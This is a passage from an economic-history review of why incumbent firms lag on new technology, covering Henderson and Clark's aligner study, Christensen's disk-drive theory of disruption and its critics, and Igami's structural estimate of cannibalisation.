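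According to the paper, testing the economic theory alone can also mislead. Suppose an incumbent spends $12 million on a new machine and an entrant spends $8 million. Each million spent brings the incumbent $3 million in sales and the entrant $9 million, so the incumbent sells $36 million and the entrant $72 million. A researcher who saw only the sales might conclude that the incumbent had limited its spending on the new machine to protect its old product, when it had spent 50% more than the entrant.

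Looking only at spending can also mislead. If the incumbent's managers knew how little they would get for each million, they might sensibly spend less. A researcher might then attribute the lower spending to fear of cannibalisation, even if the firm had no old sales to lose.

### How strong the evidence is

This is the strongest case for adaptation lag so far. Doubts about profits could plausibly explain why managers at Polaroid and Kodak hesitated, but the aligner firms committed to the new machines, spent heavily and still built worse ones. Kasper's engineers also carried over a specific mistaken assumption from the old product, which explains what they overlooked.

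Wu, Wan and Levinthal attribute poor returns to a sensible bet on the version of a technology that suits a firm's existing assets. This could explain some aligner projects, but it does not fit Kasper. Kasper's machine and Canon's were meant to do the same job and contained the same parts, and Kasper's less accurate gap mechanism did not protect any of its existing assets.

The 1993 test is less useful for showing why incumbents' research was unproductive. Engineers at a firm like GCA might have neglected the links between parts because they did not know the links mattered, or because their managers rewarded them for improving their own component. Kaplan and Henderson later argued that these two causes are hard to tell apart. The test can separate a firm's reasons to invest from what its investment produces, but not outdated knowledge from outdated rewards. Either would be a form of adaptation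 lag, though the remedies might differ.

Another weakness is that Henderson interviewed people in 1987 and 1988 about decisions that, in Kasper's case, went back to 1973. Kasper had left the industry by 1981, and by the time of the interviews everyone knew that Canon's machine had succeeded. Sending the histories back to the interviewees would have corrected wrong dates and technical errors, but not a shared impression, formed afterwards, of which mistake had been important. The story about the "copy" is still fairly credible because engineers have little reason to invent an episode in which they missed the point, although someone who had argued against the verdict at the time might have enjoyed telling it.

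Some of the published market shares also conflict. Henderson and Clark write that Kulicke and Soffa, which sold the first successful aligner in 1965, held nearly the whole market for the next nine years, but they also give Kasper about half the market by 1973. This does not affect the argument about gap mechanisms, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on exact market shares from the early years.

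Henderson and Clark accept that other factors contributed to the decline of Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA. Kasper, for example, had trouble designing an accurate automatic alignment system and running a high-volume factory, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. Henderson and Clark judge that architectural knowledge was critical in all three cases, but they do not estimate how much of the lost market share it explains.

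A study of one industry cannot show how often architectural innovation causes established firms to fail. Clark had developed the idea of architectural innovation from work on cars and ceramics, and he and Henderson chose the aligner industry partly because it offered several examples. The industry was also unusual, with small firms and very fast technical change. And because architectural and incremental innovation differ only in degree, researchers who already know which firms failed may be too ready to call a change architectural.

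Henderson also came to think that scholars were too quick to blame bad judgement when a leading firm declined. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, ask why a firm with outdated routines cannot simply set up a separate unit that works like an entrant. IBM did this for the personal computer and built a $4 billion business that, on its own, would have been the third-largest computer company in the world. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the business later ran into trouble because it could not avoid sharing assets, such as the company's reputation, with IBM's older businesses, which caused conflict with the mainframe divisions. No such conflict appears in the account of Kasper, but IBM's experience is a reason to be careful about applying the lesson of the aligners to large companies with several businesses.

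### The technology that outlived its forecasts

All the machines in the study printed with light. From 1977, experts predicted that light would soon reach its limit and that chip makers would switch to x-rays or electron beams. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, shows that these predictions kept being wrong. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on x-ray printing, but printing with light still dominated the industry in 1994.

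The experts had based their predictions on the physics of lenses. The smallest feature a machine can focus is

**smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ aperture**

where the aperture is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other details of the process. In the late 1970s k was about 1, and the experts thought 0.167 was the largest practical aperture. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.44 microns.

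A lens with a larger aperture prints finer lines, but its image is harder to keep in focus. The depth of focus, or how far the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs, is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². With k at 1, the smallest feature is wavelength ÷ aperture, so the ratio of depth of focus to smallest feature is 0.5 ÷ aperture. Chip makers at the time wanted a ratio of three, which limited the aperture to 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167.

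None of these numbers except the 0.5 was fixed by nature.

| | Late 1970s | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of focus needed, relative to the smallest feature | 3 times | About the same |
| Largest usable aperture | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| k in production | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Smallest feature at a wavelength of 0.24 microns | 1.44 microns | 0.38 microns |

Chip makers had learned to work with less depth of focus, lens makers had produced larger lenses, and better resists and process control had reduced k. In research settings k had fallen to about 0.5, which lowers the limit to 0.24 microns. The aperture limit had also depended on the design of the machine. The curved mirrors of a scanning aligner made it very hard to exceed an aperture of 0.167, but steppers, which first appeared in 1978, used lenses that could be made larger.

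Henderson concludes that people in the industry had mistaken current performance for a permanent limit. They had worked within one design for so long that they no longer noticed how much they were assuming about lenses, resists and customers when they made forecasts. This resembles Kasper's mistake about the gap, but here old assumptions encouraged firms to abandon a technology too early. A manager who ignored the forecasts in 1980 and kept improving optical machines would have been right, though they might have looked complacent.

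Forecasts of this kind can also be self-fulfilling, because firms that expect a technology to reach its limit stop investing in it. If x-ray machines had taken over on schedule, the formula would have seemed to explain why. When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chip makers to reach it within three or four years. The experts were wrong again, and chip makers went on using light to print much smaller features.

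Perkin-Elmer's engineers underestimated how far lenses and resists would improve the stepper, but experts across the industry made the same mistake in their forecasts because they thought lens technology was mature. Perkin-Elmer's mistake may therefore have had little to do with being an incumbent. Kasper's mistake was different, because Canon's engineers, working at the same time on the same kind of machine, saw that the gap between mask and wafer mattered.

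## Christensen's disk drives, excavators and steel mills

Kasper and GCA spent money on new aligners and built poor ones. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied the disk drive industry, where established firms could build the new product as well as anyone but still lost their markets to entrants. He concluded that they failed because their managers followed the practices that business schools teach.

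Christensen started a company with a group of MIT professors before he earned his doctorate. He told the management magazine strategy+business that this gave him a deep respect for managers, so he found it hard to believe press reports that blamed corporate failures on stupidity.

### What the disk-drive records contained

A hard disk drive stores data magnetically on spinning disks. Christensen published a history of the industry in *Business History Review* in 1993 and made it the basis of his best-known book, *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In the book, he used the specifications of every drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994, and recorded which firms sold each new technology first. He counted a firm as established if it had already been making drives with the previous technology, so an entrant in one generation could count as established in the next.

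The records did not support Christensen's first idea, that technology was changing too fast for the leaders to keep up. Thin-film heads, for example, were a very difficult new way of making the part that reads and writes the data, and IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on them. Of the about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. Established firms led in these heads and in every other "sustaining" change, Christensen's term for a change that gives existing customers more of what they already want.

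The changes that brought down the leaders were technically easier. Entrants mostly took standard parts and put them together in a smaller drive.

| New drive | First customers | What established firms did |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, 1978–80 | Minicomputer makers | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never launched one, and the rest were about two years late |
| 5.25-inch, 1980 | Desktop computer makers | Half of the 8-inch makers had launched one by 1985, and the others never did |
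| 3.5-inch, 1984 | Makers of portable and small desktop computers | 35% of the 5.25-inch makers had launched one by 1988 |
| 2.5-inch, 1989 | Notebook computer makers | Conner, an established 3.5-inch maker, had 95% of the market by the end of 1990 |
| 1.8-inch, 1992 | Makers of portable heart monitors | Entrants had 98% of the market in 1995 |

Henderson and Clark would class a change of drive size as architectural, but the engineers Christensen describes do not resemble Kasper's. The 8-inch drives that established firms launched in 1981 performed almost exactly as well as the entrants' drives of that year, and both groups improved their drives at similar rates. By the signs set out at the start, this is evidence against outdated technical knowledge. But the comparison covers only the one-third of 14-inch drive makers that launched an 8-inch drive, so it may leave out the firms with the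 weakest engineers.

Most firms that entered the disk drive industry failed too, even though entrants as a group took most of the new markets. Of the seventeen firms making drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been sold by 1995. Of the 129 firms that entered after them, 109 also failed.

### From desktop computers to minicomputers

In 1980 a new company, Seagate Technology, introduced a 5.25-inch drive that held 5 or 10 megabytes. Makers of minicomputers, desk-sized machines for offices and laboratories, were the main customers for 8-inch drives, and they wanted 40 to 60 megabytes.

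| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but companies building desktop computers did, because they needed something light and could not spend $3,000 on storage. Nobody knew in 1980 whether many people would want a hard drive on their desks. Seagate and the other entrants found the desktop computer makers by selling to whoever would buy.

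Christensen's account of events inside established firms owes much to Joseph Bower, who supervised his doctorate and had studied how large companies decide what to fund. In this account, engineers often build a small drive early. Marketing staff show it to the firm's best customers, who don't want it, so the sales forecast is low. Middle managers then choose which projects to recommend, and they favor products with known buyers because a manager whose product finds no market may not get another chance. Senior managers mostly see the proposals that middle managers have already chosen to support. Money and engineers go to the next large drive, and the small one runs out of both, sometimes without anyone deciding to cancel it.

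Christensen estimates that the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year in the 1980s, while the capacity a typical minicomputer needed grew by about 25%. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40% a year. The next table projects those rates from the 1981 figures.

| Years after 1981 | Minicomputer needs | 5.25-inch drive holds | 8-inch drive holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 MB | 10 MB | 60 MB |
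| 5 | 183 MB | 76 MB | 323 MB |
| 8 | 358 MB | 256 MB | 886 MB |
| 10 | 559 MB | 577 MB | 1,736 MB |

At these rates the smaller drive would need about 26 years to match the larger one, but only ten to hold as much as the customer wants. A customer who needed 40 megabytes in 1981 could switch after eight years. Once both drives hold enough, extra capacity matters little to buyers, who start to choose by price, size and reliability. The makers of the larger drive lose these customers while their product is still ahead on capacity, which they have worked hardest to improve. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch ones.

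Christensen called this disruptive innovation. A product that is at first worse by mainstream standards improves until it takes the mainstream market. He described such innovations as bringing "worse product performance, at least in the near term" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, 2014). The word soon came to mean any upheaval in business, and he tried to narrow it again. A disruptive firm starts with customers whom incumbents serve badly or not at all. Christensen (2015) argues in *What is disruptive innovation* that the taxi company Uber does not qualify, because it first won people who already hired rides and only later reached those who did not.

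### Seagate's cancelled drive

By 1985 Seagate was an established firm itself. A Scottish entrant, Rodime, had developed a 3.5-inch drive the year before, and Seagate's engineers soon built working prototypes of their own. The company's marketers showed these to desktop computer makers such as IBM. These customers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes for their next machines, while the prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The programme manager lowered the sales forecast, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project. They reasoned that the same engineers would bring in more revenue working on new 5.25-inch drives.

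Conner Peripherals, founded by former employees of Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. It had $113 million in sales in its first year, nearly all of it to the computer maker Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the company. Compaq wanted small, rugged drives for portable computers and would accept less capacity to get them. Seagate shipped its own 3.5-inch drive in early 1988.

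Seagate's executives had judged their existing customers correctly. They also moved fairly quickly once there was proof of demand, shipping their first 3.5-inch drives only about a year after Conner. A firm waiting for good evidence would have done much the same. Seagate's later choice of customers looks more like habit. By 1991 it had sold almost none of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. It sold them to its old desktop customers, many in frames that fitted them into a space designed for the larger drive. But Conner may already have won the best portable accounts, and the desktop market was large.

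The episode also complicates the cannibalisation argument. In 1985 a small drive for portables would have taken few sales from Seagate's desktop drives, so fear of losing those sales was a weak reason to wait. By 1988 the small drive was good enough for desktops, and each one Seagate sold there probably replaced a larger one. Christensen concludes that a firm can make this fear come true by waiting. He does not measure how much the fear delayed firms across the industry, which Igami later set out to do in a statistical study.

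### Excavators and steel

The book applies the same account to mechanical excavators. Until the 1950s most of them moved their buckets with cables. After the Second World War, entrants such as the British firm JCB began selling hydraulic diggers, in which pumped fluid moves the arm. The buckets on early models held about a quarter of a cubic yard, but most contractors wanted at least one. Builders bought them to dig narrow water and sewer trenches, which labourers had been digging by hand. As hydraulic diggers grew stronger, they took over larger jobs, and by 1970 only about four of some thirty makers of cable machines had successfully switched to hydraulics.

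Launching early does not always help. Bucyrus-Erie, a leading maker of cable-operated excavators, bought a small hydraulics company and in 1951 launched the Hydrohoe, which used both hydraulics and cables. It offered the Hydrohoe to its existing customers, the large contractors, but few bought it. Kodak made a similar mistake when it marketed Photo CD to the consumers it already knew. A more charitable reading, based on Wu, Wan and Levinthal's model, is that Bucyrus-Erie backed the version of the technology that suited its dealers and reputation.

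The historian Jill Lepore disputed several of Christensen's cases in a 2014 *New Yorker* article, *The Disruption Machine*. Bucyrus-Erie survived the arrival of hydraulics and continued to make giant machines for mines. It went through bankruptcy in 1994, but in 2011 Caterpillar paid more than $8 billion for it. Retreating to mining may have been its best option.

In steel, the entrants were minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces and can be much smaller than the older integrated mills that start from iron ore. In the 1960s minimill steel was good enough only for the bars that reinforce concrete, the least profitable part of the market. Integrated mills gave up that business without much regret. Minimills then moved to larger bars and rods, and later to structural beams. In 1989 the minimill company Nucor began making sheet steel, which the integrated mills had considered safe from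 minimills.

The steel case also shows why retreat can look like progress. Suppose an integrated mill sells $100 of reinforcing bar at a profit of $5 and $100 of sheet at a profit of $20. Its margin is 12.5%. If it stops making bar, its margin rises to 20%, although its profit falls from $25 to $20. A manager whose bonus depends on the margin will want to give up the bottom of the market every time a minimill enters it. The decision is also right for the firm if it can use the freed capacity to make more sheet.

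Historians of American steel give other causes more weight. Judith Stein, in *Running Steel, Running America* (1998), blames much of the decline on government trade policy that put foreign alliances ahead of domestic producers. Integrated mills also had union contracts and pension costs that most minimills did not. If the older mills could not have made reinforcing bar at a profit under any management, steel is a case where the incumbents had no good option, and choosing projects differently would not have saved them.

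### Good management or an outdated way of choosing projects

*The Innovator's Dilemma* gives three reasons why investing in a disruptive product seems irrational to an established firm. The product is cheap and likely to earn low margins, its first market is small, and the firm's most profitable customers can't use it. All three were true of the 3.5-inch drive in 1985. Each step in Seagate's decision seems reasonable. The customers described their needs accurately, the programme manager lowered the forecast to match, and the executives chose the project with the higher expected revenue.

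The mistake may lie in the procedure that connects the steps. A firm that asks its present customers what they want forecasts well as long as its customers stay the same. When a new group of buyers appears, the forecast leaves them out, however carefully staff prepare it. In 1985 the desktop market was still growing and the procedure still produced good forecasts of it, so this mistake differs from continuing to serve a market that has gone.

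Seagate had particular reason to know better because it had grown by selling a drive that minicomputer makers did not want. By 1985 the industry had gone through two such transitions in less than ten years. Executives who drew on that experience would have allowed for the chance that the 3.5-inch drive would also improve and find buyers. Christensen observes that each leading firm found a new market once, when it entered the industry, and then apparently lost the ability. Adaptation lag is a plausible explanation if people who have seen this pattern and profited from it still choose projects as though it did not exist.

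Rebecca Henderson objected on economic grounds in *The Innovator's Dilemma as a Problem of Organizational Competence* (2006). A rational firm, she argued, would fund any project it expected to be profitable. Suppose a large drive costs $10 million to develop and returns $30 million, while a small one costs $10 million and returns $14 million. The firm should fund both, because it would gain $24 million instead of the $20 million it would gain from the large drive alone. It has to choose only if it cannot raise another $10 million or hire another team of engineers. Seagate's executives compared the two projects as if they could do only one, though Conner found both investors and engineers. So if the small drive was a good investment, the incumbent rejected it at least partly because it lacked the competence to judge the new market or to serve it. Henderson saw knowledge of customers as built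 into a firm's habits, much like the technical knowledge she had studied at the aligner firms.

Her argument applies to what a firm could have expected, not to how things turned out. Of the 129 firms that entered after 1976, 20 survived to 1995, or about 16%. If a $10 million project had the same chance of success and would return $50 million if it worked, it would bring in about $8 million on average, and a competent firm would turn it down. An established drive maker probably had better odds than a typical start-up, and a company can fail even after a successful product. But in 1980, when nobody knew whether a market for desktop drives would exist, firms may have been reasonable to refuse to make them. Refusing to make later generations of drives is harder to defend, because by then firms had earlier cases to learn from.

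Henderson's paper was part of a debate in the *Journal of Product Innovation Management*, in which eight researchers, including Christensen, published six papers. Mitsufuji (2016), in *Christensen教授の弁明* ("Professor Christensen's defence"), finds that many later criticisms of the theory grew out of this debate. Christensen replied that disruption was a problem of business models, not technology. He had already replaced the term "disruptive technology" with "disruptive innovation", a change that Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, treat as part of the theory's longer development.

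His reply partly answers Henderson, because the same drive can be profitable for one firm and not for another. Suppose a drive sells for $100 and costs $70 to make. An entrant that spends $20 per drive on sales staff, support and offices keeps $10. An incumbent whose staff and offices suit more expensive drives may spend $40 and lose $10. If the incumbent would have to spend that much to sell the drive, it is right to reject it. If it would pay for the same staff and offices anyway, then most of the $40 is not a cost of the new drive, and the incumbent has rejected a profitable product because of how it does its accounts.

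Christensen later criticised such calculations himself. *Innovation Killers* (2008), which he wrote with Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih, formerly of Kodak, argues that companies undervalue new products because they assume their present profits would continue if they did nothing. That assumption is wrong if an entrant is about to take those profits. A manager can therefore do the sums correctly and still make a bad decision, because the assumption held only while the market was stable. This argument brings Christensen's explanation much closer to adaptation lag than his praise of good management suggests.

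The drive maker Quantum offers some evidence on whether the obstacle was competence or the way firms chose projects. Quantum led in 8-inch drives and was late with 5.25-inch ones. In 1984 some of its employees left to develop a thin 3.5-inch drive that fitted inside a personal computer, and Quantum financed their company and kept 80% of it. When sales of its older drives collapsed, Quantum bought the rest and rebuilt itself around the new business. By 1994 it was selling more drives than any other firm in the world. The new company's founders had the expertise they had gained at Quantum, but their project no longer had to compete with Quantum's main products for funding. One success is weak evidence, since other incumbents may have tried the same thing and failed without attracting notice.

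The middle managers' motives remain uncertain. A manager who declined to recommend a small drive may have believed that it would not sell, or may have believed that it would but decided not to risk a career on it. The first is an outdated belief, and the second is reasonable self-interest under an outdated reward system. As Kaplan and Henderson argue, the two are hard to tell apart. Christensen relied partly on interviews with executives close to the 14-inch firms, held after those firms had lost, and we can't tell from these interviews which explanation is right.

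### The disputed history

Lepore also objected to the disk-drive history. Seagate was late with the 3.5-inch drive, but it survived and bought Conner in 1996. She argued that long-run success in the industry went to firms that were good at steady improvement, whether or not they were first with a new size. Whether Seagate looks like a victim or a winner depends on whether the study ends in 1988 or ten years later. Seagate lost an important new market by being late, but it didn't suffer the downfall that readers of the book might expect.

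Michael Raynor, who had written a book with Christensen, answered in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that Lepore had confused the methods used to build a theory with those used to test it. Researchers may choose cases because they are instructive, provided that they test the resulting idea on other cases. This is a fair defence of the disk-drive study as a source of ideas. But the study, which is the best-documented part of *The Innovator's Dilemma*, cannot confirm the theory that came from it.

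The business historian Tom Nicholas connects the theory with Christensen's historical work on disk drives in *How History Shaped the Innovator's Dilemma* (2021). Like Henderson's aligner data, Christensen's history includes failed products and failed entrants, but it covers a single industry that changed unusually fast. A friend had recommended disk drives to him as the business world's equivalent of fruit flies, because companies came and went so quickly. Managers may have more time to notice a threat in industries where a product lasts for twenty years.

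Christensen's categories can also be hard to apply without knowing the outcome. The 2.5-inch drive held much less than the 3.5-inch drive, so by capacity it looked disruptive, and an entrant, Prairietek, was the first to sell it. But Christensen classes it as sustaining, because the portable computer makers who already bought 3.5-inch drives wanted something smaller. A researcher can check this in advance by asking whether existing customers want the new product, but an established firm usually has several kinds of customer, and the answer depends on which ones the researcher asks. In 2004, Danneels questioned whether the theory's criteria were clear enough to identify a disruptive technology before it had succeeded.

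### Forecasts made from the theory

The 1.8-inch drive was a natural test of Christensen's theory because it was new when he wrote. He classed it as disruptive, which implied that it would improve and move up into the market for larger drives, but it never did so on a large scale. Its best-known use was in Apple's iPod music player, launched in 2001. Toshiba, which already made 2.5-inch drives, supplied it. In 2005 Apple began replacing these small drives with flash memory, which stores data on chips and has no moving parts. Flash later replaced most drives in notebooks, but data centres still use large numbers of 3.5-inch drives.

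The 1.8-inch drive shows that a small drive can improve quickly and still fail to move upmarket, if mainstream customers gain nothing from a smaller size or another technology reaches them first. The projection of capacities accounts for neither possibility. A defender of Christensen's theory could reply that flash was the real disruption, since it was at first much more expensive per megabyte and sold mainly in small devices. That may be right, but it would explain the success of flash after the fact, and the forecast for the 1.8-inch drive would still have been wrong.

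Christensen also expected cheaper rivals to overtake the iPod, and in 2007 he said his theory predicted that the iPhone would fail, because established phone makers had every reason to fight it. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* traces the mistake to his examples, which mostly involved business customers. A company buying disk drives can list what it needs and stop paying for more. People choosing a phone for themselves also care about how pleasant it is to use, and may keep paying for improvements in that. Christensen later explained the iPhone's growth by saying it had disrupted the laptop as the main way to get online. In 2013 he predicted that more than half of American universities would be bankrupt within fifteen years, but with two years left, far fewer than half have failed.

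Lepore reports that the Disruptive Growth Fund, which Christensen helped to set up in 2000 to invest according to his theory, lost 64% while the Nasdaq stock index lost 50%, but a single fund that opened just as technology shares were collapsing proves very little. Raynor ran a better test for his book *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). He gave business students descriptions of ventures that Intel had funded and asked which had survived. Students who had learned the theory chose somewhat more accurately. The ventures were all small new businesses, so the test is better evidence of which entrants survive than of why incumbents respond late.

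King (2017) complains in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that people now use the idea to explain nearly everything. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published earlier in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baljir Baatartogtokh surveyed experts about 77 of Christensen's own examples to find out how many fit the theory.

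## Statistical studies of the disk-drive makers' delay

The economist Mitsuru Igami tried to estimate how much of the disk-drive makers' delay came from fear of cannibalisation. Igami digitised the 1977 to 1999 volumes of the *DISK/TREND* reports, an annual trade publication on the world's makers of hard drives. They contain 1,378 records on 178 firms, one for each firm in each year.

Across four changes of drive size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size. Those that did were roughly two years later than the entrants, and the rest disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank. After allowing for other differences between the two groups, such as location and whether they also made computers, Igami still found that an incumbent was about half as likely as an entrant to launch the new size in any given year. This comparison measures each entrant's delay from when the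 industry agreed on the new size, even if the firm did not exist yet, so it probably makes entrants look slower than they were.

### From sales records to the cost of launching

For the main analysis, Igami chose the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. This part of the data has 259 records, with 11 incumbents at the start and 14 potential entrants that appear later.

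Igami first estimated how readily buyers would switch between old and new drives, which determines how much new drives would cannibalise sales of old ones. Sales figures show how buyers respond to price, size and capacity, but they can make buyers look indifferent to price, because a popular drive may sell well even when it is expensive. To correct for this, Igami looked for price changes caused by production costs, partly by checking the prices of similar drives in other markets. After the correction, buyers appeared about three and a half times as sensitive to price.

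Igami next calculated profits, assuming that each firm shipped the number of drives that earned it the most, given what its rivals shipped. Under this assumption, the actual prices and quantities imply the firms' production costs. Those costs, together with buyers' preferences, determine the profit a firm would earn in any year with any number of rivals. These profits show how much less an incumbent gains from the new drive because it already sells the old one, and how much the gain shrinks each time a rival launches first.

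Launching also cost money that a firm could not recover, because engineers had to find a workable arrangement of parts and the firm had to build assembly lines. Igami inferred this cost from what firms did. A simplified version, which leaves out the option of quitting the industry, shows how. Suppose that launching would add G to an incumbent's future profits and cost C. Each firm also has private reasons to hurry or hold back, which the researcher cannot see and treats as random. Under the usual assumption about how much these vary,

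**chance of launching this year = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(C − G))**

If G is 4 and 27% of incumbents launch, C must be about 5. If half of them launched, C would be 4.

Igami's program searched for the costs that made the firms' actual choices most likely. In the full model, G depends on what every rival will do later, so for each set of costs it tried, the program had to work backwards from 1998, year by year, through several thousand possible combinations of firms.

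### Switching off one motive at a time

Igami measured the delay by comparing the shares of incumbents and entrants that had launched by each year. In the estimated model, the difference averaged 10.3 percentage points over the first half of the period. Igami then reran the model with one motive removed or one cost changed.

| Simulation | What changes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Nothing | 10.3 |
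| No cannibalisation | Each incumbent becomes two separate firms, one for old drives and one for new | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | Firms ignore the effect of their own launch on rivals | 16.5 |
| Equal launch costs | Incumbents and entrants pay the same | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalisation roughly halves the gap. In the 2013 draft, Igami attributes at least 51% of the gap to cannibalisation, although a fall from 10.32 to 5.27 is 49%. He raised the estimate to at least 57% in the final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017. Pre-emption had the opposite effect, and the gap would have been 59% wider without it.

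The draft also estimates that an incumbent's chance of launching a 3.5-inch drive in a given year rose to 37% as 1988 approached and then dropped to 1%. Demand was about to rise sharply, so firms hurried to launch before their rivals. After that, about a dozen firms were making the drives, and another entrant could not expect to recover its costs. By this estimate, Seagate's launch in early 1988 was just in time. A firm that had good reasons to wait could have no profitable way to enter a year or two later.

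### The case against inertia

Igami estimated that launching a new drive cost an incumbent $1.99 billion and an entrant $4.60 billion. If habits and bureaucracy had held incumbents back, their costs should have been higher than entrants'. Igami had already argued in a 2011 version of the paper that much of what researchers call organisational inertia might be cannibalisation. On this view, incumbents could launch more cheaply than entrants but had less to gain.

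The estimated costs, which run into the billions of dollars, are far too high to be a drive maker's real expenses, since Compaq invested only $30 million in Conner. In the model, only costs this high can account for firms not launching more often, so how the two estimates compare matters more than their size.

Even the comparison is uncertain, because an entrant's $4.60 billion pays for both a new drive and a business that, in the model, the owner can sell for $4.00 billion on leaving the industry. An incumbent already has such a business. Subtracting the resale value leaves $0.60 billion for the innovation itself, less than a third of what the incumbent pays. Igami accepts that entrants may therefore have been better at innovation, even though incumbents had the lower total cost.

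The estimates also depend on how much firms cared about future profits, which Igami had to assume. The main results assume that firms valued a dollar of the next year's profit at 88 cents. The next table gives the costs, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions. The last column is the entrant's cost minus the resale value.

| Value today of a dollar next year | Incumbent's cost | Entrant's cost | Entrant's cost less resale value |
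|---|---|---|---|
| 94 cents | 2.62 | 8.69 | −3.82 |
| 90 cents | 2.38 | 7.08 | 1.39 |
| 88 cents | 1.99 | 4.60 | 0.60 |
| 84 cents | 1.77 | 2.06 | 0.02 |
| 82 cents | 1.72 | 1.42 | 0.01 |

The incumbent's advantage in total cost shrinks as firms become less patient and disappears in the bottom row. The incumbent pays more in every row once the resale value is subtracted. Igami preferred 88 cents because lower values matched individual choices slightly better but produced too few firms making the new drive. The draft gives no margins of error for any of these costs.

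The estimates are good evidence against the claim that incumbents were too inefficient overall to compete, but they don't rule out some inertia. Igami points out that the incumbent's figure is net. A firm's experience in manufacturing and selling drives could have saved it more than its habits cost it.

### Whether managers reasoned this way

In Igami's model, firms are right on average about what their rivals will do, and they know in advance how demand and production costs will change, which no drive maker knew in 1981. Igami argues that because this assumption is the same for every firm, it is unlikely to distort the difference between incumbents and entrants.

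However, incumbents may have been slow to adapt because they and the entrants held different beliefs. Seagate and Conner, for example, judged the 3.5-inch drive with different customers in mind. A model that gives both firms the same forecast cannot detect this difference. Igami acknowledges that firms' beliefs may have differed in important ways, but lacked the data to study this.

Under the simplified formula, a firm with an outdated belief could behave just like one that has calculated soundly. Suppose the new drive would add 6 to an incumbent's profits if it took no sales from the old one, but will add only 4 because it does. One firm works this out, compares the 4 with a cost of 5, and has a 27% chance of launching. Another never considers lost sales but relies on an old forecast that the new market will be worth only 4, so its chance is also 27%. The two would look the same in the trade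 reports, and a researcher would conclude that both had allowed for cannibalisation.

The difference between the two firms would show only if their circumstances changed. If each moved the new drive into a separate company, the firm that had worried about lost sales would now expect to gain 6, and its chance of launching would rise to 73%, while the other firm's would stay at 27%. Igami's simulation of a world without cannibalisation therefore correctly predicts what incumbents would have done only if they were like the first firm.

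Igami's simulations of public policy also assume that firms respond to incentives. In one, the government pays incumbents' launch costs, and the number making both sizes peaks at eight in 1987, instead of five in 1989. In another, the law lets only the earliest adopters make 3.5-inch drives, and seven of the 11 incumbents launch in 1981. Real firms might have responded to such incentives too, but the simulations don't test whether they would have.

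A simple habit could also have produced much the same timing. A firm that built only what its best customers asked for would have held back while desktop makers had no use for small drives, then hurried to launch when those makers began to want them. The firm would appear to have weighed cannibalisation against pre-emption, although nobody there had considered either.

In a 2020 article, Igami explains that Bonanza, a program that plays the Japanese board game shogi, uses essentially the same statistical method as the disk-drive study. Its developer used records of expert games to estimate a formula that scores board positions. Such a formula can predict many of an expert's moves without describing how the expert thinks.

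### What the unexplained part may contain

Cannibalisation explains 57% of the gap. Each factor's percentage is calculated by changing that factor while the others continue to operate, and some of those others speed incumbents up. The percentages are therefore not shares of a whole, so the remaining 43% cannot simply be attributed to inertia.

Part of the incumbents' remaining delay may reflect the ordinary value of being able to wait, an option the model does not give entrants. A potential entrant appears in the data when it announces a product, which is when it is most serious about launching. In the model it must then enter or give up, whereas an incumbent can wait another year. Even the separate new-drive companies in the simulation without cannibalisation can wait.

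Outdated beliefs and slow decision-making could also have contributed to the delay. If they made incumbents less likely to launch, their effect would appear in the model as a higher launch cost, which remains when cannibalisation is removed. Some of their effect could also be in the 57% attributed to cannibalisation, if managers who seemed to fear lost sales had really underestimated the new market. The data cannot show how much they contributed to the 57% or to the rest.

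### Which incumbents moved

Igami's model treats all incumbents as alike apart from chance, so it cannot explain why some launched new drive sizes and others did not. *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) compared incumbents with one another. It examined moves into 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives among 174 organisations that made drives between 1976 and 1995.

King and Tucci found that disk-drive makers with more sales experience were more likely to enter a new market. A firm whose experience was one standard deviation above the average had nearly twice an average firm's odds of entering. They measured experience by past sales, giving recent years more weight, and controlled for the parent company's size, its nationality and how advanced its drives were. If selling to existing customers made firms rigid, the most experienced firms should have been the least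 likely to enter.

Contrary to what King and Tucci expected, firms that had already moved into one new drive size were no more likely to move again, after accounting for other differences, and may have been less likely. King and Tucci suspect that some of these were weak firms that had barely managed the previous move and had few resources left for another. A recent merger or move into a new size did not make firms more willing to change either.

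King and Tucci also estimated how many drives each group would have sold if it had made the other choice. For the 5.25-inch market, the estimates for a typical firm were:

| | Later sales if it entered | Later sales if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that entered | 87,000 | 6,000 |
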